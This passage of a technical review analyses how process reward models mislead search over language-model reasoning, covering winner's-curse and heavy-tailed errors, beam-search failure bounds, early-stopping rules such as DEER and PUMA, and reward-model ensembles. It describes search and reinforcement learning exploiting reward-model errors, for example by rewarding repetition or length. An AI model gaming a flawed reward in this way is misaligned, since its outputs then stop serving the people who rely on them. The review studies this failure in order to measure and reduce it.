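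| Pool size | Equal errors | Errors twice as large on wrong steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 63% | 59% |
| 4 | 74% | 58% |
| 8 | 81% | 50% |
| 16 | 86% | 40% |
| 64 | 92% | 16% |

More candidates always help when the scorer's errors are equally large on right and wrong steps. If the errors are larger on wrong steps, accuracy rises slightly as candidates are added, then falls well below that of a random pick, because the highest scores go mostly to wrong steps. An ordinary accuracy test might miss this problem, since the scorer is right on average and ranks a right step above a wrong one in 67% of pairs.

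#### Mistakes that the scorer always overrates

The PRM can also make the same error on similar steps. In the earlier pool of one right candidate and 15 wrong ones, where Δ = σ, suppose four of the wrong candidates make the same plausible mistake, such as treating 481 as prime, and the PRM scores all four 2σ too high. The right candidate's chance of scoring highest drops from 26% to about 4%, which is worse than a random pick.

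Some evidence suggests that particular wrong answers are unusually persuasive. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to MATH-500 problems fooled at least six of eight language models acting as judges. If the judges' errors were independent, so many joint failures would be very unlikely unless each judge was wrong most of the time.

A shared error can sometimes improve the choice. If all 15 wrong candidates had exactly the same error, and it was as likely to be low as high, the right one would come first 76% of the time, because it would have to beat only one random score instead of the highest of 15. But a wider beam would then not help, because whenever one wrong candidate outscored the right one, all the others would too. With independent errors, keeping four candidates instead of one raises the chance of keeping the right one from 26% to 61%, whereas with the shared error it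 stays at 76%.

#### Rare but enormous errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model a candidate's score as its true quality plus an independent error, and ask how good a candidate is likely to be if its score exceeds a very high threshold. They prove that selecting for high scores can be useless when the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve.

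If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the quality, an extreme score almost always comes from an extreme error. Such errors are equally likely for good and bad candidates, so the expected quality of the selected candidate returns to the average of all candidates but does not fall below it. Moderate selection could still raise quality before it falls back to that average.

If the error has light enough tails and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead keeps growing as the threshold rises. This result requires the error to be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which errors are bell-shaped and average zero at every level of quality, but only mediocre candidates have any error. At a high enough threshold, nearly every candidate that passes is mediocre with a large positive error. Similarly, in the table above, wrong steps have the larger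 errors.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models for chat to find out which case applies in practice. They scored 30,000 random strings of tokens and 16,000 texts written by a Llama model. The scores were mostly consistent with light tails, as were the results of a search for inputs with extreme scores. Heavy tails therefore seem unlikely to explain the decline that Gao and colleagues found. Kwa and colleagues suspect that it came from errors that depend on quality.

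Gao and colleagues similarly attribute most of the decline to selection pushing responses outside the range the reward model had learned to judge. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may reward length even where it no longer helps. The repetitive steps that Snell and colleagues found in their searches could have the same cause.

A PRM whose scores lie between 0 and 1 cannot give one step an enormous score, so the effect of choosing the highest score depends on which steps score near the top of the scale. A researcher could sample steps that score above, say, 0.95 and compare the share that are correct with the share among all candidates at the same position.

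### A small risk at every step

Beam search repeats this selection at every step. Joo and Klabjan analyse the risk that it discards every viable prefix. They assume that a PRM's score is the true value plus a bounded bias and an independent, bell-shaped error.

Their proof for a single selection uses a cutoff. If every viable prefix scores below the cutoff and at least one non-viable prefix scores above it, a search that keeps only the highest score must fail. The probability of this event is therefore a minimum for the probability of failure. With *V* viable and *W* non-viable prefixes, it is at least

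Φ(*a*)^*V* · [1 − Φ(*a* + Γ/σ)^*W*].

Here Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*, Γ is the largest advantage, including bias, that any viable prefix has over any non-viable one, and *a* sets the cutoff. The formula holds for every *a*, so one can choose the value that gives the highest lower bound. A search that keeps *w* prefixes fails in this way only if at least *w* non-viable prefixes pass the cutoff.

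In the pool with one viable prefix among 16 and Δ = σ, the results are:

| Prefixes kept | Minimum risk of losing the viable one, from the formula | Actual risk | Risk with random selection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 49% | 74% | 94% |
| 4 | 23% | 39% | 75% |

The formula is correct, but it gives only a lower bound on how often guided search fails, so it can't show whether the PRM helped or which method is better. In both rows, guided search is far more likely than random selection to keep the viable prefix. Independent sampling never discards a prefix, but it also can't avoid using computation on hopeless ones.

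Joo and Klabjan extend the result to many steps. The search can succeed only if it keeps a viable prefix at every selection, so the probability of keeping one throughout is the product of the probabilities at each selection. If each selection has a 1% chance of losing the last viable prefix, the total risk is about 10% over 10 steps, 63% over 100 and 98% over 400.

The requirement becomes strict for long chains. To keep the total risk to 10%, the risk at each selection can be at most about 0.1% in a search with 100 selections, compared with 2.6% in a search with four, which is about as many as in the value-guided search by Wang, Zhou and colleagues.

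According to the abstract of Joo and Klabjan's paper, non-viable prefixes become more likely to receive misleadingly high scores as the reasoning gets deeper. Their theorems do not establish this. The theorems assume that the errors stay the same or shrink with depth, because a PRM can judge better when the answer is near. All else equal, each later selection is then safer than the one before, but the accumulated risk still grows.

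#### When the model can recover

The multiplication also depends on losses being permanent. But in a long chain of thought, the model can correct almost any mistake, so nearly every prefix counts as viable under Joo and Klabjan's definition until the model runs out of tokens.

Suppose instead that a search has a 1% chance of going off course at each step and, once off course, a 1% chance of recovering at each step. After 100 steps it would be on course 57% of the time, compared with 37% if it could never recover. Over a very long chain, that figure would settle at 50% instead of falling towards zero. A PRM can raise or lower this long-run level, depending on whether it favours the steps that correct mistakes.

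#### Small errors in weighted sampling

Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) show in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* that errors can also build up when a method doesn't choose the highest-scoring step. They study a method that draws each step at random, giving more weight to steps with higher estimated value. With perfect estimates, this method produces exactly the desired mix of solutions.

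In their first example, the task is to write strings without the letter *c*, and every string of *a*s and *b*s should be equally likely. If the scorer overrates any string ending in *a* by 10%, the method writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. In a string of 100 letters, this adds about two extra *a*s, which is well within normal variation. In a string of 10,000 letters, it adds 238, nearly five standard deviations, so almost every string has too many *a*s.

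This reduces variety but not correctness, since none of the strings contains a *c*. In their other example, quality does fall, because the scorer rates each new step accurately but only after the method has chosen it. The task rewards writing 1 instead of 0, and the ideal mix would contain 73% ones. Because the late score is the same for both options, the method writes only 50% ones, as it would with no scorer.

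A PRM that recognises a mistake only when its consequences appear would have the same weakness. Its guidance would be useless, but the results would be no worse than those of unguided writing. Rohatgi and colleagues use the example to argue for letting a search go back, since the late score still contains information about the previous step.

### Would quality rise before it falls?

Some of these theories predict parts of the concave curve of step quality that *Reasoning Is Not a Race* reports, but none predicts the whole curve.

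Joo and Klabjan's theorems predict no rise, because a search that has lost every viable prefix cannot regain one. The predicted fall also has a different shape. With a constant 1% risk, the share of searches that still have a viable prefix drops by 1 percentage point at the first step but by only about 0.4 points at the hundredth, because fewer searches are left to fail. If the risk shrinks with depth, the curve flattens even sooner. A concave curve falls faster with each step, which would require the risk to grow.

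Gao and colleagues' law does predict a rise and a fall, but it concerns the number of candidates in one selection. Extending it to depth is speculative, though the calculation is simple. Suppose a search keeps the best of six candidates at every step. Each choice adds log 6 − 5/6, or about 0.96, to *d*², so *d* grows with the square root of the number of steps. If the same law held, the true reward after *t* steps would be

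0.98α√*t* − 0.96β*t*.

This curve is concave with a single peak, which matches the reported shape. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak would come at step 4, and from step 17 the search would do worse than unguided writing. With β ten times smaller, the peak would come at about step 417, after many chains have ended. The law could therefore fit almost any peak, and predicting one requires measuring α and β for step-by-step selection.

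Under random selection, the average success probability stays level. When a PRM selects the steps, it can rise and then fall only if the PRM chooses better than random early in the chain and worse than random later. However, Cinquin and colleagues found that PRM scores become more informative towards the end of a solution, which suggests that the PRM's later choices should be better than its early ones.

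Repeated selection could make step quality decline as the search gets deeper. Each round starts from the prefixes that scored well in earlier rounds, so the surviving prefixes may contain more and more of whatever the PRM overrates. After enough rounds, the text could be so unlike the PRM's training data that its errors begin to favour wrong steps. This applies to search depth the explanation that Gao and colleagues give for best-of-*n*.

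Pool size could determine whether step quality rises before it declines. In the example where errors are twice as large on wrong steps, the scorer does better than random selection with four candidates but worse with 16. A search with four candidates per step might therefore improve at first, while one with 16 would decline from the first selection. An experimenter could test this by running both searches with the same PRM and comparing each with random selection at every depth.

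## Does stopping early fix the problem?

Stopping early reduces over-optimisation only if it makes the search select less often or less strongly on the PRM's scores. Z-Score Guided Early Stopping does this by ending the guided search when the scores drop, and Zhang, Gao and colleagues report that it beats ordinary beam search and methods without a PRM. Most other stopping rules end the model's reasoning once its answer seems settled. These rules save tokens, but when *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* compared ten of them in November 2026, most also lowered accuracy.

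The rules differ in what they stop:

| What stops | What happens next | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The guided search | The search selects no further steps | Z-Score Guided Early Stopping |
| The reasoning | The model writes its final answer | DEER |
| One weak candidate | The search finishes the other candidates | Early rejection |
| The sampling of candidates | The search continues from the best one so far | The Gittins-index rule |

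### Halting the search when the scores drop

Z-Score Guided Early Stopping looks for the peak in step quality by comparing PRM scores with other scores nearby in the chain. A z-score is the distance of a number from an average, measured in standard deviations. As an illustration, suppose the last three scores were 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80, and the next is 0.55. The three earlier scores average 0.70 and have a standard deviation of 0.082, so the new score has a z-score of

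(0.55 − 0.70) / 0.082 ≈ −1.8.

A rule that halts at any z-score below −1.5 would end the search here.

Adding 0.1 to all four scores, or doubling them, would leave the z-score at −1.8. The rule therefore still works if the PRM overestimates every step by the same amount or factor, but a bias that grows along the chain can hide a decline in quality. If quality falls by 0.02 per step while the PRM's overestimate grows by 0.02 per step, the scores stay flat and the search continues.

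A z-score also does not measure the absolute size of a drop. After scores of 0.700, 0.701 and 0.702, a score of 0.698 has a z-score of −3.7, although it is only 0.003 below the average. A search whose scores have barely varied could therefore stop because of a trivial drop.

How often the search halts when quality has not declined depends on the threshold and on how many earlier scores each new score is compared with. Suppose quality never changes and the scores vary around it in a bell curve. With three earlier scores, a threshold of −1.8 would halt the search at about one step in six. With twenty, it would halt at about one step in twenty, which is still often enough that a long chain would rarely reach its end.

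A slow decline is hard to distinguish from this noise. Suppose quality falls from 0.8 to 0.6 over 100 steps and the scores have random errors of 0.1. On average, a new score would be only about 0.02 below the mean of the previous twenty, and the chance of a halt at each step would rise from 5% to about 7%. Even during the decline, noise would cause most halts. A stricter threshold would reduce these false alarms but delay the response to a real decline.

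The benefit of stopping early depends as much on what happens afterward as on when the search stops. The language model could finish the surviving prefixes without guidance, or it could answer immediately. Suppose the survivors have an average success probability of 60% at the peak, and continued guidance would lower it to 50%. Unguided completion would preserve the 60%, because success probability does not change on average without selection. An immediate answer could be much less accurate if the prefixes contained only half a solution.

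### Can the same scores find the peak?

A rule that stops the search when PRM scores are low relies on the same scores whose failure it is supposed to correct. If the PRM overrates bad steps, the search may continue long after quality has fallen.

The part of the winner's curse overestimate that is the same at every selection cancels out. For example, if every selection is among six equally good candidates with random errors of 0.1, the overestimate of 0.13 raises all the scores equally and leaves the z-scores unchanged.

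However, the overestimate may not stay constant. Joo and Klabjan allow for random errors that shrink as a solution progresses. If the errors shrank from 0.10 to 0.05, the overestimate would fall from 0.13 to 0.06. The scores of the chosen steps would drop by about 0.06 without any change in quality, and the search might stop too early.

The opposite problem could arise if the surviving prefixes accumulated features that the PRM overrates, such as repetition. The overestimate would then grow and could hide a real decline in step quality. Halting would be most useful in this case, which is also the hardest for the rule to detect.

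Still, a PRM may be better at detecting a general decline than at choosing the best step. Choosing a step depends on small differences between scores, while a decline affects the whole candidate pool. In a pool of 24 with independent errors of 0.1, the average score has an error of only about 0.02. Averaging the whole pool also avoids the winner's curse in the current round, because it includes the candidates that the search is about to discard. Averaging does not remove errors that all the candidates share.

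Zhang, Gao and colleagues report better results than both kinds of baseline on several mathematics benchmarks and with language models of several sizes. They also report that their ablations, which change or remove parts of the method, support the adaptive rule. If these results hold up, halting the search helps. Randomly swapping the halting steps between problems would test whether the z-scores find the right moment to stop. The searches would still stop equally early on average, but when each one stopped would no longer depend on its own z-scores. If accuracy stayed the same, the benefit would come from making fewer selections, and a fixed limit on search depth would work just as well.

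### Stopping the search for a higher score

Cinquin and colleagues tested a rule that limits the number of candidates instead of the number of steps. After each new candidate, the search either keeps the highest-scoring one so far or spends more compute to generate another. This is an instance of the Pandora's box problem in economics, in which someone pays to open each box and may keep only the best prize.

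If *m* is the highest score so far, *f* is the unknown score of the next candidate and *c* is the cost of drawing it, another draw is worthwhile when

E[max(0, *f* − *m*)] > *c*.

The left side is the expected improvement over the current best. The Gittins index is the value of *m* at which the two sides are equal. The search keeps sampling until its best score reaches the index.

For example, if every score between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the expected improvement is (1 − *m*)²/2. If another draw is worthwhile only when the expected improvement is at least 0.05, the index is 0.68, and the search takes about three draws on average to find a score that high. If the minimum is 0.005, the index is 0.90 and the search takes ten draws on average.

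In practice, the distribution of scores is unknown and varies between prefixes. Cinquin and colleagues start from a nearly uniform distribution and update it after each group of samples. If the first scores are all low, the expected improvement from another draw falls, so the search doesn't continue forever. They tried a fixed sampling penalty of 0.05 and one that rises as the search uses up its budget. The rising penalty encourages more sampling early on.

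| Method | Average accuracy | Tokens generated, millions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 82 |
| Greedy search, 6 candidates per step | 71.6% | 56 |
| Greedy search, 20 candidates per step | 71.2% | 187 |
| Gittins-index rule, fixed cost | 70.5% | 90 |
| Gittins-index rule, rising cost | 71.4% | 143 |
| Beam search, keeping 4 prefixes | 71.9% | 210 |

Both versions of the rule did significantly worse than best-of-8 (p = 0.012 and 0.013) and used more tokens. The version with the rising cost used about a quarter fewer tokens than greedy search with 20 candidates, at similar accuracy. But greedy search with six candidates used even fewer tokens and was no less accurate.

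This outcome makes sense because the rule is designed to find high scores efficiently, on the assumption that the highest-scoring step is the best one. When the first candidates score poorly, the search may draw more until one scores well, even if the PRM has overrated it. Better stopping decisions of this kind can't correct a bad ranking, and they may make the search more likely to select overrated steps.

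Early stopping can also limit how many complete solutions are sampled. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi et al., 2025) keeps a running estimate of how probable each answer is and stops sampling once one answer passes a chosen threshold, instead of collecting a fixed number of votes. The estimate uses confidence signals from token probabilities or a reward model.

As a simplified example, suppose there are two possible answers and each solution has an 80% chance of being right. If the first two solutions agree, their answer has a 94% chance of being right, and if the third also agrees, the chance rises to 98.5%. With a threshold of 95%, sampling would stop after the third. This calculation assumes that errors are independent. If the model tends to repeat a particular mistake, three matching answers are less likely to be right than the calculation implies.

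### Ending the reasoning when the answer seems settled

Other rules need no PRM. They interrupt the language model, ask for an answer and use that answer to decide whether more reasoning is worthwhile. DEER, by Yang, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models*, is one of the best documented. It works as follows:

1. The model reasons until it writes a word such as "Wait", which often marks a change of direction.
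2. DEER replaces that word with a prompt for the final answer, and the model writes a trial answer.
3. DEER takes the highest next-token probability at each position of the trial answer and averages these into a confidence.
4. If the confidence exceeds a threshold, usually 0.95, the model stops reasoning and writes its solution. Otherwise, DEER removes the trial answer and the reasoning continues.

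A trial answer with probabilities of 0.99, 0.97 and 0.92, for example, has a confidence of 0.96 and would end the reasoning.

Yang, Si and colleagues tested how often stopping early could work by cutting the 14-billion-parameter R1-Distill's chains on AIME 2024 at several points between 20% and 90% of their length. On about 75% of the sampled problems, at least one cut led to a correct answer, and on 36.7% a cut in the first half was enough. The model solved a few problems only when it stopped early. Choosing the best stopping point for every problem would have reduced computation by 40% and raised accuracy by 11%.

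These figures require knowing the right answer, so they show what perfect hindsight could achieve. Cutting the reasoning at several points also gives the model several attempts. If each of eight attempts had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed 57% of the time, even though no rule could identify which one.

The actual rule still improved average accuracy across four benchmarks: MATH-500, AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and AMC 2023, which is an easier competition than AIME.

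| R1-Distill model | Accuracy without DEER | Accuracy with DEER | Change in length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32 billion parameters | 70.5% | 74.6% | −37% |
| 14 billion | 67.6% | 69.3% | −43% |
| 7 billion | 51.9% | 57.6% | −30% |
| 1.5 billion | 34.1% | 36.9% | −31% |

Lengths are in words. The accuracy gains are less certain than the savings because some benchmarks are small and each model attempted each problem only once. The 14-billion-parameter model solved three more problems on AIME and two fewer on AMC, which changed the benchmark scores that go into the average by +10 and −5 percentage points.

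Some of the benefit may come from getting answers out of chains that would never have finished. In one example from Yang, Si and colleagues, the model finds the right answer, tries another method, gets a different result and then keeps checking until it runs out of space. Stopping early would help here even if the stopping rule could not distinguish good reasoning from bad.

When DEER tested for an exit at "Alternatively" instead of "Wait", the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose to 72.6%, but the saving in text fell to 31%. "Alternatively" appears less often, so the model completed longer pieces of reasoning before each test. A threshold of 0.90 saved slightly more text than 0.95 but lowered accuracy considerably.

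DEER depends on the model ending its reasoning at a stop marker, but QwQ sometimes continued past it. DEER shortened QwQ's output by 24%, but QwQ made three more errors.

Confidence is harder to interpret when answers are long. Suppose 95 of a program's 100 tokens are routine and have probabilities near 1, while the other five are important choices with probabilities of 0.5. The average is about 0.975, so the program passes a threshold of 0.95 despite the uncertainty in those five choices. With a threshold of 0.97, DEER still shortened the reasoning by 62.7% on the HumanEval coding benchmark and raised accuracy by 4.3 points. On BigCodeBench, it shortened the reasoning by 67.1% and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points.

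### Other signs that the answer is ready

Answer-convergence rules use agreement among answers instead of confidence. Liu and Wang found that models often settle on an answer well before they finish, so a rule can stop once the same answer has appeared several times. In *Early Stopping Chain-of-thoughts in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yin and colleagues (2025) ask the model for an answer after every step and count how many times in a row it stays the same. Their rule stops when this run of identical answers suddenly becomes much longer than before.

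Frequent prompts for an answer add computation. With a prompt every 128 tokens and 20 tokens allowed per answer, a chain of 10,000 tokens can require about 1,560 extra tokens, or 16%. *ESTAR* (2026) reduces the need for these prompts by training a small detector to recognise redundant reasoning. It also trains the reasoning model to propose stopping points, so the detector has fewer places to check.

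*Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2026) presents CoDE-Stop, a stopping rule that tracks how confidence changes over the chain. Correct chains often reach a confident answer early, while wrong ones tend to run long without reaching a reliably confident answer. The rule can therefore stop a chain either because an answer looks ready or because the chain appears unproductive. Stopping an unproductive chain saves tokens but doesn't produce a correct answer.

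A fixed confidence threshold also ignores what further reasoning might achieve. *OS-Pruner* (2026) addresses this by treating the decision as an optimal-stopping problem. Its policy gives a probability of stopping after each step. If π*ᵢ* is this probability at step *i*, the chance that the reasoning ends at exactly that step is

(1 − π₁)(1 − π₂) … (1 − π*ᵢ*₋₁)π*ᵢ*.

Multiplying this chance by the reward for stopping at that step, and adding up over all steps, gives the expected reward that training maximises.

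In an invented example, suppose a right answer adds 1 to the reward and each further step subtracts 0.002. The model currently has a 60% chance of answering correctly on each of two problems. Fifty more steps would raise the chance to 90% on the first problem and to 62% on the second. Those steps would subtract 0.10 from the reward, so the model should continue on the first and stop on the second. A rule based only on current confidence would make the same decision on both. The learned policy can do better only if the text of the prefix helps predict how much further steps would raise the chance of a correct answer.

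### A confident answer may come before its correction

In a self-correcting chain, the model may be confident in an answer that it is about to reject. On the 10101 problem, it might treat 481 as prime, get 484 and write "Wait" before factoring 481 into 13 and 37. DEER would prompt the model for an answer at "Wait", and if the model gave 484 with high confidence, DEER would stop the chain before the correction. A rule based on convergence would fail in the same way if the model repeatedly answered 484.

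*Stop When Reasoning Converges* (May 2026) warns that signals such as confidence and agreement can show that an answer is available before the model has finished exploring or correcting itself. The paper proposes PUMA, which first checks whether recent steps only revisit conclusions already reached, and then tests the answer. In the example, factorising 481 would be new progress, but PUMA could still stop too early if the model first spent several paragraphs restating the false result.

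*Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* tested how common the problem is in newer models. It saved one complete chain for each question and applied every stopping rule to the same text, which made the comparison fairer. It also counted the tokens that each rule spent on checking. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics and science benchmarks:

| Rule | Gemma 4 E4B | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
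| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full reasoning | 60.4% | 82.4% | 80.2% | 82.1% | 76.6% |
| DEER | 57.3% | 77.3% | 68.6% | 74.0% | 72.7% |
| Answer convergence | 57.7% | 74.1% | 65.6% | 72.1% | 72.1% |
| CoDE-Stop | 57.1% | 60.1% | 53.2% | 59.0% | 50.8% |
| PUMA | 56.3% | 79.9% | 65.1% | 78.4% | 73.8% |
| Statistical early stopping | 59.0% | 82.4% | 80.2% | 84.1% | 76.6% |
| No reasoning | 29.7% | 38.1% | 46.9% | 51.3% | 26.9% |
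| Best exit in hindsight | 70.3% | 89.4% | 86.5% | 89.1% | 85.3% |

DEER lost between 3.1 and 11.6 percentage points, whereas Yang, Si and colleagues had found gains with older models. Part of the difference may be because the audit allowed 32,768 tokens of reasoning, twice as many as the original experiments, so fewer chains may have needed early stopping to finish within the limit. The audit also sampled tokens randomly instead of always taking the most probable one, which can make endless repetition less likely.

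Stopping too early was the main cause of failure for most of the rules. In a small sample of these cases, 8 of 12 chains needed the extra steps, because they first reached the correct result or an equivalent finding near the point where more reasoning corrected the answer.

In mathematics, models rarely lost a correct answer by continuing to reason. On MATH-500, after a correct attempt, later attempts in the same chain were wrong 1.6% to 5.2% of the time, depending on the model. Sampling eight answers at each random exit point confirmed that some reversals were real, but on average they exceeded sampling noise by only about 1.2 percentage points. So on problems like these, a stopping rule would improve accuracy only slightly by preventing reversals, and it could reduce accuracy a lot by interrupting unfinished work.

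With its extra check, PUMA was more accurate than DEER on three of the five models, but less token-efficient on all five. The audit measures efficiency at a series of accuracy targets, ranging from the accuracy of answering without reasoning to that of the best exit in hindsight. It divides the tokens needed with hindsight by the tokens the stopping rule needs to reach each target, then averages the ratios. A target that the rule cannot reach counts as zero, and a perfect score is 1. With gpt-oss-20b, DEER scored 0.38 and PUMA 0.28.

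*Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models* (2025) monitors signs of uncertainty, and one version limits the probability of stopping too early on a well-posed question. It was the safest rule in the audit, nearly matching or exceeding the accuracy of full reasoning on every model, but it rarely saved many tokens. Its efficiency with gpt-oss-20b was 0.19, half of DEER's.

Choosing the stopping point in hindsight worked better than full reasoning on every model while using fewer tokens, which suggests room for improvement. The comparison favors hindsight, though, because this method tries twelve reasoning budgets and accepts the first that gives a right answer. Some of those answers will be lucky guesses, especially on multiple-choice questions.

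Results outside mathematics and science were less predictable. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, DEER raised gpt-oss-20b from 51.0% to 52.8% but lowered Qwen3.5-9B from 53.0% to 44.5%. On two benchmarks of factual accuracy, Qwen3.5-4B scored 46.5% with DEER and 52.4% with no reasoning.

Training a stopping rule did not guarantee better results either. TERMINATOR, which learns from examples when to stop, reduced R1-Qwen3-8B's accuracy in mathematics and science from 76.6% to 28.6%. The audit did not test ESTAR or OS-Pruner, which use different training methods, but they too need to work on models and problems unlike those they were trained on.

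Stopping early can also leave an answer less well justified. When a language model rated how well the remaining text justified correct answers, early exits scored lower than full reasoning in 63 of 64 comparisons. If a PRM is later used to choose among the shortened solutions, a correct answer with an incomplete derivation may score below a wrong answer with a complete one.

### Dropping weak candidates before they are finished

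Early rejection saves computation within a guided search. *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (2025) uses the search's own PRM to score partly written steps and discards the weakest before the model finishes them.

Suppose a pool has six candidates, each 100 tokens long when complete. The PRM scores them after 30 tokens, and the search drops three. The model has written 180 tokens by then and needs another 210 to finish the other three, for a total of 390 instead of 600. This saves 35% of the generated tokens, although the extra PRM scoring offsets some of the saving.

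The paper reports 1.4 to 9 times less computation on mathematics benchmarks, with no loss in final performance. It finds that partial and final scores correlate strongly, and proves under its assumptions that the risk of discarding the best candidate falls exponentially as more of the text is available. This supports using the partial score in place of the final score, but doesn't make the final score a better measure of correctness. If the PRM would overrate the false step "481 is prime" when complete, a partial score that accurately predicts the final one will also be too high, and the search will keep the step.

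Pruning can also work without a PRM. STEP, the method in *Hidden States as Early Signals*, runs many chains in parallel and rates them using the language model's internal activations. When the processor's memory fills, STEP drops the least promising chain. Compared with majority voting, it reduced average waiting time by 45% to 70% and raised accuracy by 0.4 to 7.5 percentage points.

STEP's scorer can also be wrong, but each surviving chain continues separately, so an overrated chain contributes only one solution instead of filling the beam with its extensions.

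### Which rules reduce over-optimisation?

Stopping a guided search early can raise accuracy when the remaining selections would, on average, be worse than random ones. If they would still be better than random, stopping saves tokens but loses useful guidance. A decline in progress per step is therefore not enough reason to stop, because guidance may still be selecting the better of several nearly redundant steps.

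| Rule | Effect on selection by PRM score | Main benefit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Z-Score Guided Early Stopping | Fewer selections | Less over-optimisation and fewer tokens |
| Gittins-index rule | Changes the pool size but still takes the highest score | Fewer tokens than a large fixed pool |
| CGES | None if confidence comes from token probabilities | Fewer complete solutions |
| DEER, answer convergence, ESTAR, CoDE-Stop and OS-Pruner | None on their own | Shorter reasoning |
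| Early rejection | Makes nearly the same selections sooner | Less computation per selection |

DEER and similar rules could indirectly reduce over-optimisation inside a guided search. If a solution ended at step 60 instead of step 100, the PRM would have 40 fewer chances to select a bad step. But Yang, Si and colleagues tested DEER on single unguided chains, as did the audit, so their results do not show whether it would reduce over-optimisation in a guided search.

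Early rejection could even increase over-optimisation if the search used the saved computation to generate more candidates. Halving the computation per candidate would allow twice as many candidates for the same total, which might push the pool past its largest useful size. The search would then select more strongly on the same flawed scores.

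## Do several reward models together resist over-optimisation?

Combining several reward models reduces over-optimisation when the models make different mistakes, but it cannot correct a mistake they all make. Experiments from 2023 on chat replies and summaries found both effects. There is much less evidence on step scores. Most methods for estimating how far to trust a PRM's score rely on a single PRM, and nobody appears to have published a test of several separately trained PRMs guiding a search through long chains of thought.

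### Three rules for combining scores

A reward-model ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same text, with a rule that turns their scores into one. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three such rules. If *k* models give a text the scores *r*₁ to *rₖ*, the combined score is one of these:

- Mean: *r̄* = (*r*₁ + … + *rₖ*) / *k*
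- Minimum: min(*r*₁, …, *rₖ*)
- Mean less a penalty for disagreement: *r̄* − λ · [(*r*₁ − *r̄*)² + … + (*rₖ* − *r̄*)²] / *k*

The penalty is the variance of the scores multiplied by λ, which sets how much disagreement costs.

Suppose five PRMs score two steps from the problem about the prime factors of 10101, and only one of them gives the false step a low score:

| Step | Five scores (invented) | Mean | Minimum | Mean less 3 × variance |
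| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 481 is prime (false) | 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.88, 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| 101² − 10² = 91 × 111 (right) | 0.75, 0.72, 0.70, 0.68, 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The mean selects the false step, and the other two rules select the right one. The penalty works here only if λ is above 2. Coste and colleagues used 0.5 for best-of-N, but their reward models had unbounded scores. Scores between 0 and 1 have a variance of at most 0.25, so with λ = 0.5 the penalty could subtract at most 0.125.

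Taking the minimum means that one low score is enough to reject a step, which is a problem when the models sometimes score correct steps too low. If each of five PRMs wrongly gives a low score to 10% of correct steps, independently of the others, the minimum will be low for 41% of correct steps. The minimum also works badly when the models use the scale differently. Math-Shepherd's PRM accepts far fewer correct steps than the Qwen PRM, so the minimum of the two would mostly be Math-Shepherd's score.

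### Five small models against one large one

Coste and colleagues followed the design that Gao and colleagues used to study over-optimisation. A reward model with seven billion parameters, trained on human preferences, stood in for the true reward. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote two replies to each of 46,000 instructions, and the large reward model labelled one of each pair as better. Coste and colleagues then trained five small reward models on those labels, with 44 million parameters each in the main experiments. The five differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. Because human annotators often disagree, the researchers also made a version of the data with 25% of the labels flipped.

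The best-of-N experiments used up to 12,500 replies per instruction. Taking the ensemble's minimum score or penalising disagreement between its models kept the true reward from declining, even with flipped labels. Taking the mean prevented a decline only when the labels were clean. At the largest sample size, the ensembles improved on the average single model by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with flipped ones. Ensembles of four and five models performed similarly, but ensembles of three did noticeably worse.

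Those are large gains for five models that differ so little. All five trained on the same flipped labels, so the benefit did not come from averaging over different annotators.

Reinforcement learning was harder. The minimum and the disagreement penalty reduced over-optimisation but did not stop it, until Coste and colleagues also penalised the language model for drifting away from its original version. The reward then became

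*R* − β log[π(reply) / π₀(reply)],

where *R* is the ensemble's score, π is the probability that the model in training gives the reply, and π₀ is the probability under the original model. With an ensemble, β = 0.01 was enough to prevent over-optimisation, with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed β = 0.2, and performance suffered.

The mean failed because training on it pushed the language model towards text that some of the five reward models overrated and others did not. With flipped labels, the variance among the five models' scores grew about 2.5-fold during training on the mean, compared with about 20% with the disagreement penalty.

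Best-of-N looks like the better guide to what an ensemble would do in a beam search, since both leave the language model unchanged. But a long search selects much more strongly, so the encouraging best-of-N result covers only the opening of a long chain of thought. Choosing among 12,500 replies corresponds to a Kullback–Leibler divergence of 8.4. Keeping the best of six candidates adds at most about 0.96 per selection, so a search could pass 8.4 at its ninth step.

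### Habits that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using preference labels from people. They asked how different the members of an ensemble need to be. They pretrained five copies of T5, an older Google language model, with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times. This gave them 25 reward models for each task and model size, so they could compare ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run with ensembles whose members did not.

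On held-out data from the same source as the training data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. At three billion parameters, they averaged 71.4% accuracy on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 outputs was best. Models from the same pretraining run tended to overrate each other's choices, which suggests that an ensemble built from them would overrate those outputs too.

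The table compares best-of-N results on the summaries. The win rate is how often the selected summary scored higher than one written without selection, according to a larger T5 reward model:

| Scorer, three billion parameters per model | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| Single reward model | 85.3% |
| Mean of five, same pretraining | 87.3% |
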